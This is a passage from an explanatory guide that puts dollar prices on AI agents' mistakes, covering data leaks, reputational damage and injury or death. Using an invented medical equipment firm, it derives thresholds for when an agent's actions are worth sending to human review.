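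That is a serious problem for an insurer predicting the cost of one particular leak. It matters less for an approval rule, because L is an average, and when a few losses are enormous, nearly every individual loss is far from the average. In the 2020 data, the average incident cost $19 million, but over 90% cost less than that. Even a perfect estimate of the average would have failed a test like Cyentia's. An operator should worry more that the cost per record changes with the size of the leak, which one flat price can't reflect.

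### Why the cost per record falls

Some costs of a leak barely depend on its size. The firm has to find out what happened and which regulators to tell, whether the file covered 500 customers or 50,000. Mailing more customers costs more in total, but less per letter. In the 2020 data, a quarter of incidents cost less than $7 per record and a quarter cost more than $2,500.

A log-log model can capture this pattern. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of records, n, which is the same as assuming that

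loss = A × nᵇ,

where A and b are constants estimated from past leaks. If b is 1, every record adds the same amount and the flat price is right. If b is below 1, the cost per record falls as the leak grows.

Cyentia published the probability that a leak of a given size will cost at least $10,000, $100,000 and so on. The median losses below, each exceeded by half of leaks that size, follow from those probabilities:

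| Records leaked | Median loss | Median loss per record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About $100,000 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | About $200,000 | $200 |
| 10,000 | About $400,000 | $40 |
| 100,000 | About $800,000 | $8 |

Each tenfold increase in records doubles the median loss, so b is about 0.3. A flat price of $160 per record is close to the median at 1,000 records but 20 times too high at 100,000.

### From a typical loss to an average one

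Actual losses scatter so widely around the line that an operator also needs their distribution. For 5,000 records, interpolating between Cyentia's figures for 1,000 and 10,000 gives these chances:

| Records leaked | At least $10,000 | At least $100,000 | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.4% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 (interpolated) | 92% | 68% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
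| 10,000 | 93.0% | 71.1% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

The median loss from a leak of 5,000 records is about $330,000. But the threshold has to be based on the average loss, which is about $7.5 million if losses follow the lognormal curve that Cyentia fitted. More than half of that average comes from the 1% of leaks that cost over $100 million.

A small firm can't lose more than it has, so those rare cases can't be relevant to its private loss. If the invented firm would go bankrupt after losing $10 million, its own average loss is about $1.8 million, and the rest would fall on people it couldn't pay. The same data therefore support $330,000, $1.8 million or $7.5 million, depending on which question the firm asks. $800,000 is within that range, so the flat price may be tolerable for a file of this size, though only by luck.

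*Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) put the cost of a typical incident below $200,000, or about 0.4% of the organisation's annual revenue. More recent data point to higher losses. For 2015 to 2024, the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports a median loss of $603,000 per incident, an average of $14 million and a 95th percentile of $32 million. For organisations with revenue under $100 million, the median was $357,000 and the 95th percentile was $9.1 million.

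These figures cover every kind of security incident, including ransomware attacks, but an agent that emails a file to the wrong address is more like an employee who makes the same mistake. Cyentia estimated a median loss of $6,900 in 2024 for accidental disclosures and insiders' misuse of data combined, although one in ten of these incidents cost at least $1.6 million. That would make the average loss at least $160,000, over 23 times the median.

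The loss data also has a selection problem. Only about 1,900 of the 56,000 incidents in the 2020 study had public loss figures, and Cyentia suspects that cheap incidents are the least likely to have them. If the invented firm's agent sends the file to the wrong supplier, who deletes it and confirms this in writing, the mistake will probably never appear in any dataset. If only one wrong send in ten became the kind of incident Cyentia records, and the other nine cost almost nothing, the firm's $1.8 million average would fall to about $180,000. A firm that counts every wrong send in p has to include the harmless ones when it calculates L.

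### What the customers lose

All of these estimates measure what leaks cost organisations. Customers may also spend time changing passwords, lose money to fraud, or worry about who has seen their medical details. The organisation's costs include the credit monitoring and help desks that reduce this harm, but exclude the harm that remains.

In the running example, the invented firm assumes a harm of $10 per customer. The Department of Health and Human Services values unpaid time at $20.27 an hour, so half an hour spent checking bank statements is worth about that much. Fraud that cost one customer in a hundred $1,000 would add another $10 per customer, so $10 is a low estimate. It is also an average, and might be far too low for a customer whose employer learns about an illness.

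At $10 each, the harm to 5,000 customers comes to $50,000. An operator that counts everyone's losses should add this harm to its own costs, but it can't simply add $50,000 to the $800,000 from the flat price. IBM includes regulatory fines and customer discounts in an organisation's costs, and the operator should remove these from a social price because they are transfers.

### Prices set by law

Some laws set a price for a leak so that victims don't have to prove what they lost. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, damages range from $107 to $799 per consumer per incident (Cole and Ocampo, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*, 2025). The maximum was $750 until January 2025 (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024). The range applies only to certain data breaches, consumers can recover their actual losses if those are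 greater, and the next adjustment for inflation is due in January 2027 (Clym, *CCPA penalties and fines*).

For 5,000 customers, the range is $535,000 to $3,995,000. What the invented firm would pay, if anything, depends on whether the law covers the firm and the leak, and on how many customers sue. If there were a one-in-five chance that every customer recovered the maximum and a four-in-five chance that none recovered anything, the expected payment would be $799,000.

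The statutory range measures harm only roughly. A legislature may set damages high enough to deter careless firms or to make small claims worth bringing, and a person who receives $799 may have lost $10 or $10,000. Still, the range is a public judgement about what a leak should cost, and legislators have more authority to make that judgement than the firm's managers do.

European courts have set smaller sums for the loss of control over personal data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in November 2024 that people whose data had been scraped from Facebook could claim compensation for losing control of it, without showing that anybody had misused it, and suggested about €100 each. In January 2025 the General Court of the European Union ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for causing his internet address to be sent to Meta in the United States. For 5,000 people, these sums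 come to €500,000 and €2 million. But a scraped phone number and an internet address reveal less than a list of who uses a breathing device at home, so neither sum applies directly to the invented firm's file.

### What people say their privacy is worth

The firm could also ask its customers to put a price on their leaked data. Some would refuse because they consider privacy a right, and the others' answers would depend on how the firm asked.

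Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, offered gift cards to 349 shoppers at a mall in return for completing a survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to whatever he or she bought with it. Some shoppers received one card and then had the chance to swap it for the other:

| Card the shopper started with | Offer | Share who ended with the anonymous card |
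|---|---|---|
| $10, anonymous | Give up anonymity for $2 more | 52.1% |
| $12, linked to name | Give up $2 for anonymity | 9.7% |

The two groups faced the same pair of cards. About half the shoppers offered an extra $2 to give up anonymity refused, so they needed more than $2 to part with it. Economists call the minimum a person would take "willingness to accept". About a tenth of the shoppers asked to give up $2 for anonymity agreed, and the rest weren't willing to pay that much. The order of the options also seemed to matter. Among shoppers who chose between the cards without starting with either, 42% took the anonymous card when it came first and 27% when it came second.

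Willingness to accept seems a fairer measure of a leak's harm than willingness to pay, because customers already have their privacy and lose it through the firm's mistake. Asking what they would pay for protection treats their privacy as something they have yet to buy. But people who name a price for giving something up have no reason to keep it low, and their answers could be so high that the firm would have humans review almost everything.

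In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked people how much money they would want for sharing their Facebook data, and randomly varied whether sharing was the default and which price range people saw. Valuations were 14% to 22% lower when people had to opt out of sharing than when they had to opt in. Showing people a price range of $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100 lowered valuations by 37% to 53%.

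An effect of that size would matter if the firm based its price on a survey. If a survey with the higher range gave a value of $10 per record, the lower range might have given $4.70 to $6.30. The file's price would then fall from $50,000 to between $23,500 and $31,500, and the threshold would roughly double. The firm can reduce this problem by asking different customers in different ways and reporting the spread. It should also ask about the records it holds, because gift card purchases and Facebook activity are poor substitutes for a medical delivery history, and people who agree to share data for money are in a different position from people whose data is leaked to a stranger.

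### The threshold for the file

With 5,000 records, a $5 review and a reviewer who catches every error, the threshold is 1 in 1,000 times the dollar price per record:

| Basis for the price | Per record | Loss for 5,000 records | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed harm to customers | $10 | $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| California's minimum | $107 | $535,000 | 1 in 107,000 |
| Flat price from the 2025 edition | $160 | $800,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
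| California's maximum | $799 | $3,995,000 | 1 in 799,000 |

The highest price is about 80 times the lowest, and the prices measure different things. The first row is harm to customers, the flat price is a cost to the firm, and the California figures are what the firm might owe its customers. Adding the rows would count some losses twice.

Yet every row leads to the same decision unless the chance of sending the file wrongly is below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of an error rate that low, the firm would need about 30,000 sends in a row without a mistake, which would take 150 years at 200 such files a year. Until it has better evidence, it should review every file.

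Reviewing all 200 files costs $1,000 a year. If one send in 1,000 is wrong, the reviews prevent $10,000 of expected loss a year at the lowest price and $799,000 at the highest. Review would still be worth its cost if reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. At that catch rate and the lowest price of $50,000, review breaks even when about one send in 1,360 is wrong. At one in 1,000, it is narrowly worthwhile, because each $5 review prevents $6.80 of expected loss.

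The $50,000 also leaves out the firm's own costs, and including even one of them widens the margin. The firm would have to write to all 5,000 customers, which would add $20,000 if each letter cost $4 to prepare and send (an invented figure). At $70,000, the threshold with the poor reviewers would be about 1 in 1,900 and each review would prevent $9.52 of expected loss, so the firm wouldn't have to settle what privacy is worth.

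### When one record leaks

An agent that serves customers will probably send out single records far more often than whole files. For example, the firm might ask it to email a patient's delivery history to a clinic. Dividing the $800,000 loss by 5,000 gives $160 per record and a threshold of about 3.1%. But that $160 is a share of the cost of one large investigation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a small one.

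Extending Cyentia's line down to a single record doesn't work either. It gives a median loss of about $25,000 and a threshold of 0.02%. The one-record leaks that became public and had a known cost were probably unusual, since a misdirected email seldom makes the news. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and neither is based on suitable data.

The firm would do better to build the price from its parts. If a privacy officer spends two hours on each misdirected record at $60 an hour, the officer's time costs $120. The harm to the patient depends mostly on who receives the record. Suppose that in 99 cases out of 100 the recipient is a stranger who deletes the email, and the harm is $10. In the other case, the recipient is an estranged relative who now knows the patient's address, and the harm is $20,000. The average harm is then about $210, the total loss is $330,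 and the threshold is about 1.5%.

All of those figures are invented, but the firm can replace them one at a time as it logs real mistakes. It can also adjust the loss using the information the agent has about each email. A record addressed to a clinic the firm has dealt with for years may carry almost none of the $20,000 risk. The loss is then about $130, and a review is worth $5 once the chance of error exceeds about 3.8%. If the address is a personal one that somebody supplied in a chat ten minutes earlier, and a mistake has a one in ten chance of causing serious harm, the loss is about $2,130 and the threshold falls to about 0.23%.

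## Pricing damage to reputation

Even after an operator pays for repairs and compensation, its agent's mistake can keep costing it money, because people who hear about the mistake may stop trusting the firm. Customers may buy less, suppliers may want payment in advance and lenders may charge more. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) defines reputational loss as the fall in the present value of a firm's future cash flows from lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs. Fines, repairs and compensation are separate, so an operator that counts them in L should not count them again as reputational loss.

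Nobody sends an invoice for lost trust, so economists usually estimate its cost from share prices.

### How an event study works

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. If bad news arrives and the price falls by more than the rest of the market can explain, the extra fall is an estimate of what investors think the news will cost. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use the standard steps:

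1. Take about a year of daily share returns from before the news and fit the line: expected return = α + β × market return. β measures how strongly the share follows the market.
2. Subtract the expected return from the actual one to get the abnormal return, and add up the abnormal returns from the day before the news to the day after.
3. Multiply the total by the company's market value to convert it to money.
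4. Subtract fines and compensation. The remainder is the reputational loss.

Suppose a listed company worth $2 billion admits that its agent leaked customer data. Its α is zero and its β is 1.2. The market falls 0.5% over the three days, so the company's expected return is −0.6%. Its shares fall 2.6%, so the abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $40 million. If investors expect a $3 million fine, $5 million in compensation and $2 million in repairs, the remaining $30 million is the reputational loss.

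That $30 million could easily be due to chance. A share that typically moves 1.5% a day for reasons specific to the company will move about 2.6% over three days, so a 2% fall is unremarkable. Researchers therefore average over many companies.

The estimated loss also depends on the benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) considers bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. If a researcher compares Intel with an industry index that includes AMD, AMD's gain will raise the index and make Intel's loss look too large.

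### Estimates from fraud and cyberattacks

Karpoff and colleagues studied 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 companies with enough data, abnormal returns, summed over every announcement in a case, averaged −38%. Together, these companies lost $152.5 billion of market value. Legal penalties accounted for 8.8% of the loss. Another 24.5% was the correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated. The remaining two thirds, or $101.5 billion, was the reputational loss, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

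An operator should not estimate its reputational loss by multiplying its likely fine by 7.5. Karpoff and colleagues calculated reputational loss as what remained after subtracting other estimated losses, so it includes any error in those estimates. They also deliberately included the cost of managers' time and new controls. The companies they studied had misled investors about their own finances, which is a much stronger reason to distrust a firm than one wrong action by its agent.

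Cyberattacks are a closer comparison. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examined 307 attacks from 2005 to 2017 in which outsiders stole personal information from American companies. The companies' abnormal stock returns over three days averaged −0.8%. The average was −1.1% when the attackers took financial information such as card numbers, and −0.2% otherwise, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

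In a 2020 presentation of the study, Kamiya and colleagues also reported that 99% of a $104 billion fall in market value was beyond the companies' out-of-pocket costs. This figure is much weaker evidence. It covers only 75 attacks, chosen because the company's shares had fallen. If attacks had no effect and three-day returns varied by the 2.6% above, about half the companies' shares would still have fallen, by an average of 2.1%. Kamiya and colleagues also had cost information for only 21 of the attacks and in effect counted the costs of the rest as zero.

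Rivals' shares fell as well, by 0.37% over three days, so rivals did not simply profit from customers leaving the attacked companies. When customers move to a competitor, an operator that uses social prices should not count the profit that moves with them.

Other estimates vary widely. Makridis (2020) begins *Do Data Breaches Damage Reputation?* by noting that there is little evidence of a lasting decline in breached companies' share prices or financial performance. The insurance broker Aon puts the average fall in shareholder value after a "reputation risk event" at 27%, according to Insurance Journal's *Reputation Risk Can Overshadow Ransom in Cyberattacks, Aon Says* (2025). An operator would have to multiply that figure by the chance that an incident becomes such an event.

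### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Armour and colleagues took advantage of an unusual feature of British financial regulation. Between 2001 and 2011, regulators normally announced a case only once, after they had decided the penalty, so researchers did not have to add up price changes over years of leaks and lawsuits. After excluding cases with earlier leaks or other confusing news, they had 40:

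| Average, as a share of company value | Harmed customers or investors (26 cases) | Harmed third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was 1.41% of company value. This was about nine times the fines, as Armour and colleagues report in their abstract, but about five times the fines and compensation combined.

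The 2.31% loss is statistically significant and the 0.43% gain is not. Armour and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the people harmed trade with the firm. Customers who learn that their bank mis-sold mortgages have reason to expect worse treatment, but a failure to check for money laundering gives them no such reason. Two earlier American studies also found little or no reputational loss when the victims were outsiders.

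The evidence that harming outsiders costs nothing is thin. With only 14 cases, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a loss of 1.5% is possible. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions to the regulator, which have no obvious victim. Customers might react differently if an agent injured a passer-by. The size of the effect for harm to customers or investors is also uncertain. When Armour and colleagues put most of the excluded cases back, that abnormal return shrank to −1.32%, though the average for third parties stayed near zero.

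Company disclosures fit the same pattern. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes.

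If the pattern holds, an operator that bases its review threshold on reputation alone will leave outsiders unprotected. Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $1 billion, and one wrong action in 10,000 becomes public. If the victims are customers, publicity costs the company 2.31% of its value, or $23.1 million, so each wrong action costs it $2,310 on average. If a review costs $5 and catches every error, the operator should review any action with more than about a 0.22% chance of being wrong. If the victims are outsiders, the reputational loss is zero, so the operator would never review the action, even if each mistake cost an outsider $50,000. A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

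### Operators without traded shares

Most operators, including the invented medical equipment firm, have no share price to study, but the firm can count the customers it loses. Suppose its agent leaks the file of 5,000 customer records, and 12% of those customers leave within a year, compared with 8% of similar customers whose records were not in the file. The firm has then lost about 200 customers because of the leak. If each would have brought in $300 of future profit, the loss is $60,000. This estimate is too low if customers outside the file also heard about the leak and left.

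Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack that exposed financial information, companies' sales growth was about 3.2 percentage points lower than at matched companies without an attack, although the result met only the weakest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. For a firm with $10 million in annual sales, that would mean $320,000 less in sales, or $64,000 less in profit at a 20% profit margin.

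For small mistakes, an operator could send a random half of its borderline actions to review, let the other half through, and compare what the two groups of customers buy afterwards. Suppose 5% of the unreviewed actions are wrong, each mistake costs $20 in future profit, and profit per customer typically varies by $100. The average difference between the groups is then only $1, and detecting it reliably would take about 157,000 customers in each group. It is easier to follow the customers the agent is known to have failed, but they may differ from the rest. Li, Chang and colleagues, in *How does AI agent (vs. IVR system) service failure impact customer purchase*, study how failures affect purchases for agents that give product information, comparing them with failures of automated phone menus.

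The firm could also ask customers whether they would leave after a mistake. Asking is cheap, but changing supplier takes effort, so fewer customers may leave than say they would.

Breach surveys can also be used to estimate the cost of lost business. In IBM's 2026 survey, lost business and the cost of detecting and investigating the breach together made up 63% of the average cost, or about $3.1 million. The 2025 edition reported lost business separately, at 31% of the cost, and put the total cost at $160 per customer record. Multiplying the two gives about $50 a record, or $250,000 for the invented firm's file, which is four times the estimate from counting customers.

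The smaller number is probably the better one for this firm, once the firm has real data to calculate it from. The breached organisations in the survey may not know why a customer left. If their lost business includes sales missed while systems were down, part of it is unrelated to trust and wouldn't apply to an agent that sends a file to the wrong address, since that causes no downtime. IBM also sells security products, and *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns that cost estimates from security vendors need more transparency.

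### Reactions to AI failures

There is too little direct evidence about AI to put a price on reputational damage. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents, about 25 times the average fall after a cyberattack. But it covered only five firms, so one firm could account for most of that average. For example, a fall of 80% at one firm and 6% at each of the other four would average about 21%.

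The evidence on named systems consists mostly of embarrassing failures. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in deployed language models, found reputational damage in almost 90% of them. About a fifth of those cases were severe, and the operator often took the system offline, as the delivery company DPD and the car dealer Chevrolet of Watsonville did with their chatbots. A failure usually has to attract attention before anyone can collect it, so the 90% can't be the chance that an ordinary mistake damages a firm's reputation. The shutdowns also don't show how many customers left. As of November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues still listed the effect of AI incidents on share prices as future work with their data.

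### The chance that anyone hears about it

Event studies measure what happens after news comes out, but most agent errors never become news. The price of one wrong action is therefore

custom lost from the person affected + (chance of publicity × loss if it becomes public).

The first part needs no publicity, because the patient whose delivery the agent cancelled already knows.

Suppose the invented firm expects 10% of those patients to leave, and loses $300 on each one who does. That adds $30 per wrong cancellation. Suppose a news story would also drive away 800 other customers, a loss of $240,000. If one wrong cancellation in 2,000 leads to a story, publicity adds another $120. The firm has already estimated that fixing a wrong cancellation costs $404 on average, so L is $554, excluding the cost of any injury to the patient.

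Each year, reviewing all 2,000 cancellations to catch about 22 wrong ones would cost $10,000, slightly too much on repair costs alone. With reputation included, the answer depends on the chance of publicity:

| Chance that a wrong cancellation becomes news | Loss per wrong cancellation | Review threshold | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $434 | 1.15% | $9,490 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $446 | 1.12% | $9,750 |
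| 1 in 2,000 | $554 | 0.90% | $12,110 |
| 1 in 200 | $1,634 | 0.31% | $35,720 |

With perfect reviewers, reviewing every cancellation is worthwhile if the chance of a story is above about 1 in 10,000. The firm can't tell from its own record whether the chance is that high. After 22 wrong cancellations and no story, it could be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 13%.

The firm could improve its estimate by pooling data with similar firms. If together they had made 40,000 such mistakes and five had become news, the chance of a mistake becoming news would be about 1 in 8,000. Counting the stories is hard, however. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in four prominent AI incident databases. The firm also can't assume that a mistake will stay private if it says nothing.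 Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company disclosures and found that the companies responsible had reported fewer than 2% of them themselves.

Errors with a common cause should be priced higher, because a reporter is more likely to cover 300 deliveries cancelled on the same day than one. Suppose one wrong cancellation in 100 is the first in a run like this, each run has a one in ten chance of becoming news, and a reviewer who catches the first error can stop the rest. Catching an error then prevents a further $240 of expected reputational loss, which raises L from $554 to $794 and lowers the threshold to about 0.63%.

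## Pricing injury and death

The $554 estimate for a wrongly cancelled delivery covers only the hypothetical medical equipment firm's losses. It leaves out harm to the patient, who may go without a breathing device and, very occasionally, die. To include that harm in L, the firm needs a price for a small chance of death.

### What a statistical life is

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one person who would have died will live. Economists call the $14.2 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). To calculate it, they divide what a person will pay by the reduction in that person's risk:

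$1,420 ÷ (1/10,000) = $14.2 million.

The people in this example have priced a small risk to themselves, not their lives. Few of them could raise $14.2 million, and someone facing certain death might give up everything to escape it. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, says the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency proposed replacing the term because it sounds like a price on individual lives, and preferred to quote dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $14.2 million is equivalent to $14.20 per micro-risk.

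### Where the figure comes from

Most estimates come from wages. Employers usually have to pay more to fill a job that is more dangerous than an otherwise similar one, and the extra pay shows what workers will accept for the extra risk. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of workers who receive $910 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand such workers together receive $9.1 million, and on average one of them dies from the extra risk.

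Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and location, so researchers have to separate pay for danger from pay for everything else. Workers may misjudge the danger, and those who take risky jobs may mind risk less than other people. Wage studies also leave out people without jobs. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) explains that the method doesn't transfer to children, who earn no wages and may not understand the risk.

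Surveys can cover anyone and any hazard. Researchers describe a risk and ask what people would pay to reduce it. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and they find tiny probabilities hard to compare. Viscusi cites research on household chemicals in which people would pay far more to cut a risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to get a much larger reduction that left some risk.

The two methods produce a wide range of estimates. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* lists the 26 behind the agency's default figure, 21 from wages and five from surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fitted a curve to them and took its average, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA acknowledges that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error. Researchers have published many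 more studies since then. Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, cite an OECD review of 277 studies covering 49 countries.

### Official values

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. For 2022 it was $12.5 million, about 17% above the EPA's default in 2022 dollars.

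British values are much lower than American ones. British transport planners have used roughly £2 million per death avoided in recent years, based on surveys from the 1990s. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, valued a year of healthy life at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. The American health department's central value for a healthy year, used earlier to price the late breathing device, is $726,000.

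All these agencies use an average for the whole population. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi, 2025) reports that the average VSL is 1.9 times the value for American workers at the 10th percentile of income, if the VSL rises in proportion to income. If an operator matched the price to each patient's income instead of using a single average, it would review fewer of its poorer patients' cancellations.

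### Non-fatal injuries

American transport analysts price an injury as a fraction of the VSL. The fractions in the department's 2013 guidance depend on the severity of the injury, and come from estimates of how much healthy life each level costs:

| Severity | Example | Fraction of VSL | Price at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Sprained finger | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | Brief concussion | 0.047 | $667,400 |
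| Serious | Several broken ribs | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | Ruptured spleen | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | Severed spinal cord | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |

Each fraction is an average for its level, so $42,600 is probably too much for a sprained finger. The scale also describes crash injuries, so it is a poor fit for a patient who falls ill without equipment.

For illness, the firm can multiply the loss in quality of life by its duration and by the price of a healthy year. Suppose a patient goes to hospital after a missed delivery and loses 0.4 of full health for 30 days. At $726,000 per healthy year, the loss is 0.4 × $726,000 × 30/365, or about $23,900, not including the hospital bill. If one wrong cancellation in 50 led to such an illness, the average loss would be about $477 per wrong cancellation.

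### The threshold for a cancelled delivery

In the invented running example, a wrong cancellation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient. At a VSL of $14.2 million, that risk costs $1,420. The patient also suffers $80 of inconvenience, so L = $1,500. If a review costs $5 and catches every error, p* = 5/1,500, or 0.33%.

At that threshold, an unreviewed cancellation carries about a one in three million risk of death for the patient, because there is a 1 in 300 chance that the agent is wrong and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the error is fatal. This is about a third of a micro-risk, priced at $4.73. The other 27 cents of the $5 is the expected cost of inconvenience.

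At the agent's error rate of 1.1%, reviewing all 2,000 cancellations a year would cost $10,000 and prevent $33,000 of expected loss to patients if reviewers caught every error. The risk of death therefore justifies reviewing them all, regardless of the chance of a news story, if reviewers catch at least 30% of the errors. That is more than twice the share that Anthropic's paid testers caught.

The firm has far better evidence for the VSL than for the 1 in 10,000. It could be wrong about that chance by a factor of ten in either direction, which matters much more than the choice between two agencies' prices:

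| Chance that a wrong cancellation kills | Loss at $10.7 million | Threshold | Loss at $14.2 million | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,780 | 0.05% | $14,280 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,150 | 0.43% | $1,500 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $187 | 2.7% | $222 | 2.3% |

An average risk also doesn't show which patients are in danger. Suppose one cancellation in 100 affects a patient who depends on the equipment, and a wrong cancellation has a 1 in 100 chance of killing that patient. The other 99 patients face no risk of death. The average risk of death from a wrong cancellation is still 1 in 10,000, but L is $142,080 for the dependent patient and $80 for the others, so the thresholds are 0.0035% and 6.25%. If the firm can identify the dependent patients, it can review their 20 cancellations each year for a total of $100.

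These figures cover only the patient's losses. Adding the firm's own loss of $554 raises the average L to $2,054 and lowers the review threshold to 0.24%. For patients in no danger, L becomes $634 and the threshold becomes 0.79%. An average error rate of 1.1% is above that threshold, so even these patients' cancellations are worth reviewing.

### Two American agencies change course

In its January 2026 economic analysis of new emission limits for combustion turbines, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. EPA (2026) argues that its earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision" by publishing single estimates, and that health effects have become more uncertain as pollution has fallen.

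The agency especially criticized a shortcut that applies one average benefit to every ton of pollution, even though the harm depends on where the ton goes and who breathes it. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. It plans to keep reporting emissions in tons and to resume pricing the benefits once it is confident enough in the modelling. For the turbine rule, it estimated that operators would save $34 million to $87 million overall, and it listed the health effects without pricing them.

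Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. They add that a national standard is a policy choice, and that studies have found harm below it. They also object that the EPA still prices compliance costs, even though those are uncertain too. If deaths have no price, nobody can compare them with those costs, and the agency will tend to issue rules that are too weak. Hubbell used to lead the EPA group that produced these analyses, so he is defending his own work, but that doesn't weaken the argument about costs.

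Milford, in *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, notes that the EPA's 2024 proposal for the same turbines gave low and high estimates from two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older people on Medicare. Milford also reports that the agency has since left health benefits out of a final rule on waste burners and a proposed rule on sterilisation plants. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) introduces an essay in which Susan Dudley, a specialist in regulation, faults the EPA for failing to reform how it calculates benefits.

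The EPA mentioned the valuation of deaths as one source of uncertainty, but its argument is mostly about how many deaths a ton of pollution causes. The invented firm is similarly unsure of its estimate that the risk of death is 1 in 10,000. If it left out that risk because the figure is a guess, the patient's loss would be $80, the threshold would be 6.25%, and the agent would cancel nearly every delivery unchecked. The EPA is right that a single estimate can mislead, but using a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would solve that problem and still count the risk.

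The second change came in 2024, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products, issued guidance that valued a child's statistical life at $26 million, twice the adult figure. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children’s*, Commissioner Trumka, who supported the change, expected it to save many children and hoped that other agencies would copy it.

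The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives four reasons:

- Other agencies use one value for all ages.
- The evidence came from four surveys, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and covered illnesses instead of product accidents.
- The value would halve on a child's 18th birthday.
- Courts might strike down rules that relied on it.

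The notice also says that the doubled value in the guidance was meant for sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a result depends on an assumption. The commission has returned to a single value. Its criticism of the surveys is persuasive, and a co-author of the research behind the guidance had also warned that the ratio was uncertain. But the weakness of the evidence for doubling doesn't show that parents value both risks equally. A firm that delivers equipment to children could calculate its threshold with and without the doubling. Doubling the VSL in the running example raises L to $2,920 and lowers p* to 0.17%, so at a 1.1% error rate the firm would review the cancellation either way.

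### Whether a regulator's price suits a firm

A regulator uses the VSL to decide how much safety to buy for the public, and the public largely pays for it. Stricter car standards, for example, make cars more expensive, so drivers pay for their own protection. If the invented firm skips a review, however, it saves $3 of reviewer time and the patient bears the risk. The firm may pass on some of the saving through lower prices, but it has an obvious reason to put a low price on the patient's life. Using a published figure that it did not choose removes part of that temptation.

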